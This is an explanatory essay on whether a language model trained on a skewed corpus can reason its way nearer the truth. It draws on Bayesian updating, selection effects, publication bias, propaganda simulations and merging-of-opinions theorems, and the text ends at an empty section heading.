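# Can sound reasoning correct a language model trained on a skewed corpus?

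## What is a skewed corpus, and what would correcting it mean?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating which words are likely to come next. It learns those estimates from a very large body of text, its training corpus, and most of what it can state about the world comes from there. A skewed corpus misrepresents the world in a consistent direction, through false statements, omissions or distorted frequencies. The model's answers tend to reproduce the skew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists such skew among the causes of model error, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

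Many current models, though, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them further after they have learned from the corpus. Either step might make a model more accurate than the text it learned from. A person who has read only one side's account of a war faces much the same problem, and philosophers and statisticians worked on the general case long before language models existed.

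### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as a process in which the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. The model predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

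Kalai and colleagues treat the corpus as a sample from a distribution *p* over texts. Pretraining fits a second distribution, *p̂*, to minimize the average of −log *p̂*(x) over texts x drawn from *p*. The average is smallest when *p̂* equals *p*. This measure doesn't depend on whether the texts are true, so a model scores worse if it gives a low probability to a false sentence that is common in the corpus.

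A language model does more than copy its training text. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs some ability to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and needs the rules of chess to continue a chess game. Its weights therefore hold methods as well as statements. The model might apply those methods to the statements, and this possibility is what makes the question worth investigating.

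Researchers call the product of this phase a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to the later stages of training, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy. The knowledge is still present in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Those probabilities, before any reasoning or new evidence, are its pretraining prior.

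Post-training turns the base model into something usable, and Verma divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers which one people liked better, often through a second model that predicts people's preferences. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using all three on an unusually well-documented open model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents another open model, whose reinforcement learning scores come from software that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs a program against its tests. A score like this, which does not depend on opinion, is called a verifiable reward.

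*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a model on its own scored attempts. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, it gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

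A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached 1. The task is difficult because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as individual letters. Writing out the spelling added no new information, but it let the model use what was already in its weights. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the first author's birthday. If the corpus does not contain the date, longer reasoning cannot supply it.

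### Bayes' rule

The standard account of how evidence ought to change an opinion is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the evidence is seen. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3:1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3:4 after a positive result, or a probability of 3/7 (about 43%).

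Now suppose that the 30% came from a handbook that was wrong, and that 60% of healthy patients actually test positive. The true ratio is then 3:2, the odds after a positive test are 3:8, and the probability is about 27%. A doctor who trusted the handbook would still say 43%, even though the calculation was correct. A language model can make similar errors because its corpus shapes both its prior odds and how much weight it gives to a piece of evidence.

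### Four kinds of skew

Corpora depart from the truth in several ways, some of which leave evidence that a reasoner could use, while others leave hardly any.

Random errors differ from source to source. Suppose a hundred documents give someone's birthday, forty of them correctly. If the other sixty contain independent mistakes, these scatter over 364 wrong dates. No wrong date appears more than a few times, so the right one stands out. A corpus with only random errors is noisy rather than skewed, because its errors have no common direction. It is an easy case that the others can be compared with.

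Coherent errors are mistakes that many sources share or that follow one rule. If the sixty documents had all copied one faulty encyclopedia entry, the wrong date would lead by sixty to forty. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created both random and coherent errors in 20,000 paragraphs of English Wikipedia. In the random version, a program replaced each name with an arbitrary name of the same type. In the coherent version, it applied a single mapping throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Every altered paragraph about an uprising in Paris now places it in Tokyo. Random replacement disrupts the usual patterns of which names appear together, but the consistent mapping preserves them, so comparing the altered paragraphs with one another doesn't reveal the errors.

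Omission can skew a corpus even if every statement in it is true. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. For example, web text may under-report that grass is typically green because everyone assumes it, as *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes. A corpus can also contain little about whole populations. Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages and a major source of training text, was 42% English in a late 2025 release, with Russian next at 6.5%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). What people discuss mainly in smaller languages will be scarce in such a collection. Adding languages helps with that gap, but *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) raises the harder question of whether some information is missing from everyone's descriptions. The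 selection rule is the process that determines which facts get reported, and a reader of the corpus sees only its results.

The last kind of skewed corpus contains true statements in misleading proportions. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half, although terrorism killed sixteen people that year. Even if every article were accurate, the coverage as a whole would mislead anyone who judged how common a cause of death was by how often it was mentioned. The three outlets differ politically but divided their coverage in nearly the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have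 revealed the skew.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* repeats an old observation from language research that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". People write about murder but rarely mention breathing, so a model that learned from word counts alone would rank murder as more common than breathing.

### Two senses of bias

Skew is usually called "bias", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes the everyday meaning as partiality or prejudice, an attitude that someone ought not to have. In statistics, bias is systematic deviation, defined as the average value of an estimate minus the true value. Skew here is meant in the statistical sense, as distance from the truth about the world, whatever its political direction.

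Much research on language models concerns the other sense. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), for example, scores models on collections of stereotyped sentences and finds that their preference for these sentences emerges early in pretraining and then levels off. Such a score does not by itself measure how far a model is from the facts.

An association can be both inaccurate and unwelcome. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found women represented as younger than men across occupations and social roles. Nine language models carried the same association, but US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Guilbeault and colleagues chose age because claims about it can be checked against fact, whereas there is no agreed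 standard for judging whether one group is better than another. Many readers will also find the association unwelcome, but it counts as skew because the census contradicts it. It would equally count as skew if women were represented as older than men.

The statistical sense also shows why a larger corpus may not help. Hahn and Harris give the standard decomposition, in which an estimate's mean squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance. Collecting more text from the same sources shrinks the variance, which comes from accidents of sampling, but leaves the bias unchanged, so the model's estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong figure. The formula also shows that a little bias can be worth having if it reduces the variance enough, so estimates should be judged by their total error. Suppose 30% of a population will catch a disease, and we estimate that rate from a sample of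 five people. The plain proportion in the sample is an unbiased estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.042. Adding one imaginary case and one imaginary non-case before calculating the proportion biases the estimate towards one half but reduces its mean squared error to 0.025.

### Sound reasoning

Sound reasoning here means valid inference and coherent updating. Valid inference is drawing only conclusions that follow from one's premises, and coherent updating is changing one's degrees of belief as the laws of probability require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) describes the second part as Bayesian epistemology, which treats those laws as conditions of coherence and adds a rule of probabilistic inference. Logic textbooks use "sound" more strictly, for a valid argument whose premises are also true. The weaker meaning is more useful here because a skewed corpus puts the truth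 of the premises in doubt.

Coherence alone does little to determine which prior odds a person should start with. Two people can both be coherent, start from different prior odds and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Philosophers call the question of which starting points are permissible the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists it among the questions Bayesians disagree on.

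Psychologists have observed something close to sound reasoning from false premises in the laboratory. In experiments from the 1960s reviewed by Hahn and Harris, people saw chips drawn from one of two bags, one with, for example, 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other with the reverse. They then said how confident they were about which bag it was. Their confidence moved in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule required, partly because they underestimated how informative the draws were. Their own estimates of the strength of the evidence predicted their changes in confidence better than the true values did. Their judgements were therefore more consistent with one another than with the actual contents of the bags, although they also made some errors in combining the evidence.

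### What would count as a correction

A model corrects its corpus if it ends nearer the truth than the corpus was, for reasons that would work again.

Testing whether a model is "nearer than the corpus" to the truth requires a baseline, and Krestnikov shows how to build an exact one. In that study's main mathematical corpora, each problem appears twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution a probability of one half, so a model that reliably gives the right solution more than half has improved on the text. Outside such constructed cases the baseline is rougher, but it still requires some record of the truth from outside the corpus, like the census in the study of age. A rising training score cannot replace that record. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly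 correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The condition about reasons excludes luck. A model that contradicted every widely repeated claim would be more accurate than its corpus where the corpus was wrong and less accurate everywhere else. It is less clear whether the condition also excludes a list of approved answers. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This improves accuracy, but if the gain comes from people who already knew which beliefs were false, it need not extend to errors nobody has noticed, and those people deserve more of the credit than the model's reasoning does.

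A model might be corrected in three ways. The first is reasoning over what is already in its weights, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word whose letters it could not count directly. For a skewed corpus, the hope is that the model will detect conflicts between the false statements it learned and some of the true statements or methods it also learned. The second is new evidence at the time of use, such as a document, a search result or a measurement. The third is a reward during training, which changes the weights. The value of new evidence or a reward depends heavily on whether it provides an independent check, meaning evidence whose errors do not have the same cause as the corpus's errors. Yang and colleagues warn that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence. A proof checker's results do not depend on what the web repeats, but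 a second language model that grades the first may have been trained on the same pages.

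## Why does selected evidence mislead a perfect reasoner?

Omissions and distorted frequencies can mislead even a reader who reasons without error, and ten flips of a coin are enough to show how.

### Four heads in ten flips

Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and a listener considers the two equally likely. A reporter who never lies flips it ten times out of the listener's sight, then announces that flips 2, 5, 6 and 9 came up heads. How probable is it now that the coin favours heads?

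Eliezer Yudkowsky posed this puzzle, with three heads instead of four, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He answers that the probability "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

If the reporter picked those four flips before tossing the coin, the listener has a fair sample. A head is twice as likely from the heads-biased coin as from the other, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is the heads-biased one. Four heads raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

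If the reporter names every head, the other six flips must be tails, and each tail halves the odds. The odds that the coin is heads-biased are then 2⁴/2⁶, or 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20, so the same true announcement now counts against that hypothesis.

The reporter might instead want the listener to believe the coin is heads-biased, and so name four heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least four. The listener then learns only that there were four or more heads. The heads-biased coin produces that many 98.0% of the time and the tails-biased coin 44.1% of the time, so the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in favor of the heads-biased coin, a probability of 0.69.

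If there are fewer than four heads, this last reporter says nothing, and a listener who knows the rule should then put the odds at 28 to 1 against the heads-biased coin. She hears four heads 71% of the time and raises her probability for that coin to 0.69. The other 29% of the time, she hears nothing and lowers it to 0.03. Her probability averages 0.50, where it began, so the reporter can't push her in a predictable direction.

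A listener who takes the announcement for a fair sample has no such protection. Every time she hears four heads, her probability that the coin is biased toward heads rises to 0.94, yet a tails-biased coin gives the reporter four heads to announce 44% of the time. If the reporter flips the coin twenty times, there are more flips to choose from, and that figure rises to 94%. The announcement is then almost worthless to someone who knows the rule (odds of 1.06 to 1), but the trusting listener still goes to 0.94.

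All these listeners multiply correctly, but they use different likelihood ratios because the probability of hearing a report depends on the reporter's selection rule as well as on the coin. Their evidence is that a reporter following a particular selection rule announced four heads, which is a different event from four heads coming up.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the door with the money, switching always loses.

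A listener may ignore the selection rule exactly when a report is equally probable in every situation in which it would be true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) examines how often it holds. The reporter who picked flips 2, 5, 6 and 9 in advance meets the condition, because if those four flips are heads, the announcement is certain whatever the other six did. The reporter who names four heads at random does not meet it, because the probability of that same announcement depends on the other flips. It is certain if they are all tails, but has one chance in five if exactly one other flip is heads and one in 210 if all ten flips are heads.

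Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather rarely, and that it fails in a class of settings that includes the Monty Hall problem. The remedy is to reason about everything the speaker might have said and under what circumstances. This is hard because the listener often can't list the possible reports, let alone assign them probabilities.

### The clever arguer

Most selected evidence comes from someone with an interest in the conclusion. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more, writes at the bottom of a page that this owner's box contains the diamond, and then fills the lines above with the signs that favour that box.

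The signs are real, but the bottom line would have been the same whatever signs the boxes carried, so that line is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer who first lists every sign on both boxes and then writes down a probability of 85% produces a page that looks much the same, but different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number.

Suppose the law forbids the arguer to lie and the buyer can't inspect the boxes. The buyer's opinion doesn't have to go wherever the arguer wants if the buyer has some idea of how much an arguer would find to say in either case. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, one reader proposed that the buyer should lower the estimate as soon as the arguer begins. Yudkowsky replied that the estimate should start at one half, rise with each point, and fall sharply when the arguer stops, because the buyer then learns that there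 are no more points to come.

In the coin example, suppose the reporter who names every head lists them one at a time. After the fourth, the listener knows there are at least four heads, and the odds are 2.2 to 1. If the reporter then adds that there are no others, the odds drop to 1 to 4.

Selected evidence can still be informative, and Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody filtered it. A blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond, just as four selected heads still moved the informed listener's estimate from 0.50 to 0.69. Courts hear an arguer for each side, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when a question has two sides, but less well when it has many. It also fails if both sides leave out the same facts, as when the politically opposed news outlets in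 the Our World in Data study gave heart disease so little coverage.

A reasoner who knows exactly how someone produced the evidence still cannot recover the missing information. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a judge who initially thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses which investigation to run, but must report its result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

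If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. The judge's reasoning is sound and the belief is unbiased, since half of the defendants rated at 50% are guilty. But the judge knows less than a full investigation would reveal, and the prosecutor chose what to leave uncertain.

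### When honest reporters select alike

Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) concentrates on listeners who are wrong about the selection rule. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will land tails about a hundred times in ten thousand flips. A reporter who mentions only those tails can persuade a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails. If the listener is deciding between this coin and one that lands tails 99% of the time, each reported tail multiplies the odds of the second by 99.

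A single reporter of this kind is manageable because her reports will differ from everyone else's. Davis worries more about pressures that lead many well-meaning people to select facts in the same direction. In a toy model, facts come in three equally common colours. Blue facts seem to favour one political faction, green facts seem to favour the other, the Greens, and grey facts favour neither. People living among the Greens may report what they like, but their neighbours punish anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones.

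Suppose nine facts bear on a decision: three blue, three green and three grey. Each person can safely mention only one blue fact. Different people choose different ones, so all three reach the public, but each comes up a third as often as a green or grey fact. Davis scores the discussion by its entropy, which is highest when all nine facts get equal attention. The score is 3.17 when people report every fact, 3.03 when they report cautiously, and 2.58 when partisans suppress the blue facts altogether.

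Caution loses little on those figures. But Davis says the assumptions are invented, and a commenter on the essay doubted that entropy measures the loss properly, since hiding three facts that all point one way is worse than losing three at random. The commenter seems to be right, because entropy ignores which way the facts point, and the listener in the coin example was misled because the hidden facts pointed one way.

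The toy model shows how pressure on honest reporters could distort the proportions of facts in a corpus without removing any fact entirely. A reader who counted mentions would conclude that blue facts were a third as common as green ones, and comparing the cautious reporters with one another would not correct the error.

Davis's partial remedy is for people to say how they selected their evidence, so that listeners can correct for the selection. In Davis's words, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Web pages seldom include this information, so a reader of a large corpus usually has to work out the selection rule, which is a separate problem.

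### The Tobacco Strategy

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates selective reporting across a scientific community. It takes the term "Tobacco Strategy" from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who documented how cigarette companies resisted the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954, for example, an industry research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable research and questioned the rest.

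The simulated scientists compare two options, which can be thought of as medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who think B is better try it on, say, ten patients and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.

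Policymakers do no research. They start out doubting B, and they learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A, without altering any result or influencing any scientist.

Under many settings, the scientists correctly become almost certain that B is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse. Without the propagandist, the policymakers reach the correct belief slightly later than the scientists.

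As a rough calculation, suppose B works 55% of the time and twenty scientists each test it on ten patients per round. About 26% of these trials, or five per round, will have fewer than five successes by chance. If a policymaker listens to ten of the scientists, their results in a typical round multiply the policymaker's odds on B by about 7, but the propagandist's five or so results divide them by about 24. The odds therefore fall by more than two thirds each round. The policymaker would need to listen to about sixteen of the twenty scientists to break even.

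Some of this effect comes from counting the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the simulation without the duplication and found a similar but weaker effect. In the rough calculation, removing the duplication lowers the break-even point from sixteen scientists to nine.

Small studies help the propagandist most directly. With 100 patients per trial instead of ten, the share of misleading results drops from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Small effects also help. If B worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient trials would make it look worse than A. Policymakers are easier to deceive when they consult few scientists, and often when the scientific community is large. If they listen to the same number of scientists as the community grows, they hear about the additional studies only through the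 propagandist, who has more results to choose from. A long scientific debate also helps a propagandist who is already winning, because it allows more rounds.

The cigarette companies also paid for their own studies and published the favourable ones. A propagandist who does this in the simulation should make each study as small as possible. With a budget for 1,000 patients, one large trial would almost certainly favour B, but B would fail in about 450 of a thousand one-patient trials, and the propagandist could publish only those. Passing on other people's results is cheaper and less risky, and Weatherall and colleagues find that it often works better in large communities with difficult problems.

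Selected evidence can also mislead without bad intent. In another version of the model, a journalist replaced the propagandist. The journalist supplied all the policymakers' information and tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the average result in favour of B was stronger than the average result against it. But they got there more slowly than policymakers whose journalist picked two results at random.

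Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. This is true of the study results, but the policymakers ignore who sent each result and why, which is also evidence. They treat the propagandist's selection as an ordinary sample, as the listener who reached 16 to 1 did. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust their updating to allow for filtering, or identify a propagandist by comparing the statistics of different sources, but leave both ideas for later work. The simulation therefore shows what happens to careful reasoners who don't suspect selection. It cannot establish that the strategy worked in the 1950s, so Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record for that.

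### Readers who know about publication bias

The opposite assumption, that the reader knows the selection rule precisely, leads to a much more hopeful result. Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, apply it to publication bias, in which a study's outcome affects whether it is published. In their example, a scientist wants to know the size of an effect, μ. Each study gives an estimate X that varies around μ with a known standard error σ. Journals publish a study only if it is statistically significant, meaning that X is further from zero than a threshold *k* (1.96σ at the usual 5% level).

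A naive reader treats the published estimates as a fair sample. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the published estimates average about 2.0, and the reader's estimate settles at that figure, which is four times the true effect. Reading more papers only makes the reader more confident in the wrong figure.

The informed reader uses a different likelihood for each published estimate *y*:

likelihood of *y* given μ = f(*y* | μ) / P(|X| > *k* | μ)

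The numerator is the probability density that the naive reader uses. The denominator is the probability that a study would be significant, and so published, if the true effect were μ. When σ is 1, that probability is 5% for an effect of zero and about 85% for an effect of 3. Dividing by it gives more weight to effects near zero, which compensates for the unpublished studies. As published studies accumulate, the informed reader's estimate converges on the true value.

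In principle, a reader can recover the truth from a heavily selected literature, but Heesen and Bright acknowledge that this takes demanding assumptions. Their scientist makes no mistakes in a difficult calculation, other researchers collect their data in good faith, and journals publish all the significant results and no others. The scientist also knows all of this. A reader who doesn't know the publication practices may still be able to learn them from the published results if they start with a sufficiently open mind, but generally not if they have ruled out the distortion that is actually present.

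Pretraining seems to put a language model in the naive reader's position, at least at first, because it rewards the model for predicting the estimates that journals published. The corpus also contains papers that explain publication bias, so a model may be able to describe the correction and even apply it. We would need experiments to find out whether models do discount selected sources.

Heesen and Bright construct a case in which the informed scientist prefers publication bias. She needs to know only whether the effect is positive or negative, and each study takes some effort to read, so a very strict publication threshold helps her by leaving a single decisive study to read. They call the case contrived and use it to present the strongest argument for the opposing view before they answer it.

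They answer that science mostly reaches the public through "go-betweens", such as journalists, civil servants and consultants. Few of them know how journals select studies. Telling them that publication bias exists doesn't fully solve the problem, because they lack a working scientist's sense of which results are reliable. Most go-betweens are therefore closer to the naive reader than to the informed one.

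Heesen and Bright compared the two readers numerically on the more usual task of estimating an effect's size. The naive reader did worse in every case. When reading took no effort, both did best if journals published everything, and in two of the four settings this held at every level of reading effort they tried. They conclude that there is a good case for measures like preregistration, in which researchers put a study on record before running it, even if the scientists who bear the burden could have corrected for the bias themselves.

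## Can a reasoner find the skew from the data alone?

A reader who does not know the selection rule would have to infer it from the reports it shaped. A family of theorems about how opinions change as evidence accumulates gives one reason to think this might be possible.

### When Bayesians come to agree

In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) trace a strong version of this hope to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage held in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative. Two people who see the same signals should then end up agreeing, however different their initial beliefs were.

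In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule from different priors. If the two agree on what events are possible, their opinions about the future of the stream will converge, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarize it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

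QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, gives the exact condition for Pat's and Quinn's forecasts to converge. Let P and Q be the probabilities that Pat and Quinn assign to events in the stream. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so that Pat rules out nothing that Quinn considers possible. Quinn then assigns probability one to the gap between their forecasts shrinking to zero, where the gap is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the stream. If Quinn also rules out nothing that Pat considers possible, Pat assigns probability one to the same outcome.

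In one of the lecture's simulations, a skeptic initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, but neither rules out any bias in between. The coin's true rate of heads is 65%. After 600 flips, 386 of them heads, the skeptic puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 64% and the optimist at 65%. (Strictly, a different theorem covers this run, because both of them give probability zero to any exact long-run share of heads, including 65%.) By contrast, two people who are certain from the start, one that the share is 30% and the other that it is 75%, will never change their estimates, whatever the coin does.

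Absolute continuity is a strong condition, and weaker ones are enough for some purposes. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes many cases where absolute continuity fails but forecasts of the near future still converge at almost all times.

All these results concern forecasts of the stream. If the stream consists of newspaper reports, two readers may agree exactly on what tomorrow's papers will contain and still disagree about what happened. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of economists who want to know what a policy will do. Even if they could perfectly forecast the estimates that other researchers will publish, they could still not know the policy's effect.

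### When the truth is not among the options

Savage's argument also assumes that the reasoner gives the truth some probability. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that when every hypothesis under consideration is false, belief becomes confined to a particular set of them as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for a very general class of models that belief gathers around the hypotheses nearest the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

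If the true probability of each outcome x is p(x) and a hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the log probability under the true distribution exceeds the log probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 75%. The divergence is 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.054 for the 75% hypothesis. A typical run of 100 flips, with 60 heads, therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by nearly a million. The reasoner becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more flips make it more certain.

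The naive reader of a biased literature made this kind of mistake by considering every possible effect size but only one way that results get published. Pretraining also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus's distribution of texts and the model's, so it moves the model towards the nearest available description of the corpus.

Berk also showed that belief need not settle down. Suppose the coin is fair and the reasoner considers only 30% and 70% as the chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 70% by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 10,000 flips that difference is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, which is enough to make the reasoner nearly certain of one of the two values. But heads and tails will keep overtaking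 each other forever, so the reasoner will keep switching between the two values.

An obvious remedy is to consider more hypotheses, including some about how the evidence reached the reader. This protects against confident error but creates a different problem.

### Nine favourable studies in ten

Suppose a share θ of all the studies of some treatment are favourable. Journals print each favourable study with chance *a* and each unfavourable one with chance *b*. The printed literature then contains favourable and unfavourable studies in the ratio θ*a* to (1−θ)*b*, so

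printed odds = θ/(1−θ) × *a*/*b*

A reader finds that 90% of printed studies are favourable, which is odds of 9 to 1. This could mean that 90% of all studies are favourable and journals print fairly (*a*/*b* = 1), or that only half are favourable and journals are nine times as likely to print those (*a*/*b* = 9). A share of 75% with *a*/*b* = 3 also fits, as does 25% with *a*/*b* = 27.

Reading more printed studies cannot distinguish these accounts. Each gives the next printed study a 90% chance of being favourable, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1. Suppose a trusting reader gives fair printing a probability of 80% and the ninefold preference 20%, while a suspicious reader reverses those probabilities. After a million printed studies, both hold the same probabilities as before. Their forecasts of the printed literature are identical throughout, which satisfies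 Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but the trusting reader still expects 82% of all studies to be favourable and the suspicious reader expects 58%.

Economists call this an identification problem and distinguish it from the imprecision of a small sample. Manski (2026) defines identification problems in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* as the difficulties that persist even when the sample grows without bound. Better data may still resolve them.

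Better data could come from an audit. Suppose an auditor gets a list of completed studies from the researchers who ran them, picks 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable ones, and looks up which of them the journals printed. If the journals printed 45 of the favourable studies and 5 of the unfavourable ones, *a*/*b* is about 9 and θ is about one half. These hundred studies would make it possible to estimate θ, which a million printed studies alone would not. The auditor's sample doesn't need the right mix of favourable and unfavourable results, because the calculation uses only the printing rate within each group, but it does need to come from a source other than the journals.

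Economists have estimated a similar skew in published research. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) uses systematic replications, in which researchers repeat a set of published studies, to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Once researchers know those chances, they can correct the published estimates.

A reader without an audit could try to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. For a literature that is 90% favourable, that is arguably fair printing. The philosopher Richard Swinburne has defended the general principle that simplicity is evidence for truth. Manski objects that "simplicity" is vague and that there is no serious foundation for thinking simpler hypotheses more likely to be true. The printing example seems to support Manski, at least for selected evidence,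 because a reader who always preferred fair printing would be wrong about every literature whose journals printed selectively.

### Doubt about what the signals mean

The trusting and suspicious readers disagree substantially about the journals. Acemoglu and colleagues found that such disagreement can persist even when people are almost sure how their signals relate to the truth.

In their example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people see the same endless series of signals, each *a* or *b*. In the textbook version, both people know that a signal matches the state with a fixed chance above one half, say 70%. If 70% of the signals are *a*, both become certain of A.

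Now suppose one person is nearly sure that the signals are right very close to 70% of the time, and the other that they are right very close to 71% of the time. Each allows a tiny chance of being wrong about this, in which case they would treat the signals as uninformative. If the long-run share of *a* is 70%, the first person becomes almost certain of state A. The second had all but ruled out that share, so they conclude that the signals are uninformative and return to their initial opinion. Before seeing the signals, each expects to learn the truth and the other to fail. If their initial probabilities for A were 1/3 and 2/3, their final opinions will differ by at least 1/3 whatever signals they see.

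Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small, the two people's opinions come very close together and stay there for a long time before the finer details of the data drive them apart. For the families of doubt they analyse most closely, whether agreement lasts depends largely on how quickly the probabilities a person assigns fall as frequencies get further from the expected one. Agreement survives if they fall very fast, as in a bell curve, but not if large surprises remain relatively probable. People never see infinitely many signals, so the period of near agreement may be the one that matters in practice.

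### What incomplete evidence still establishes

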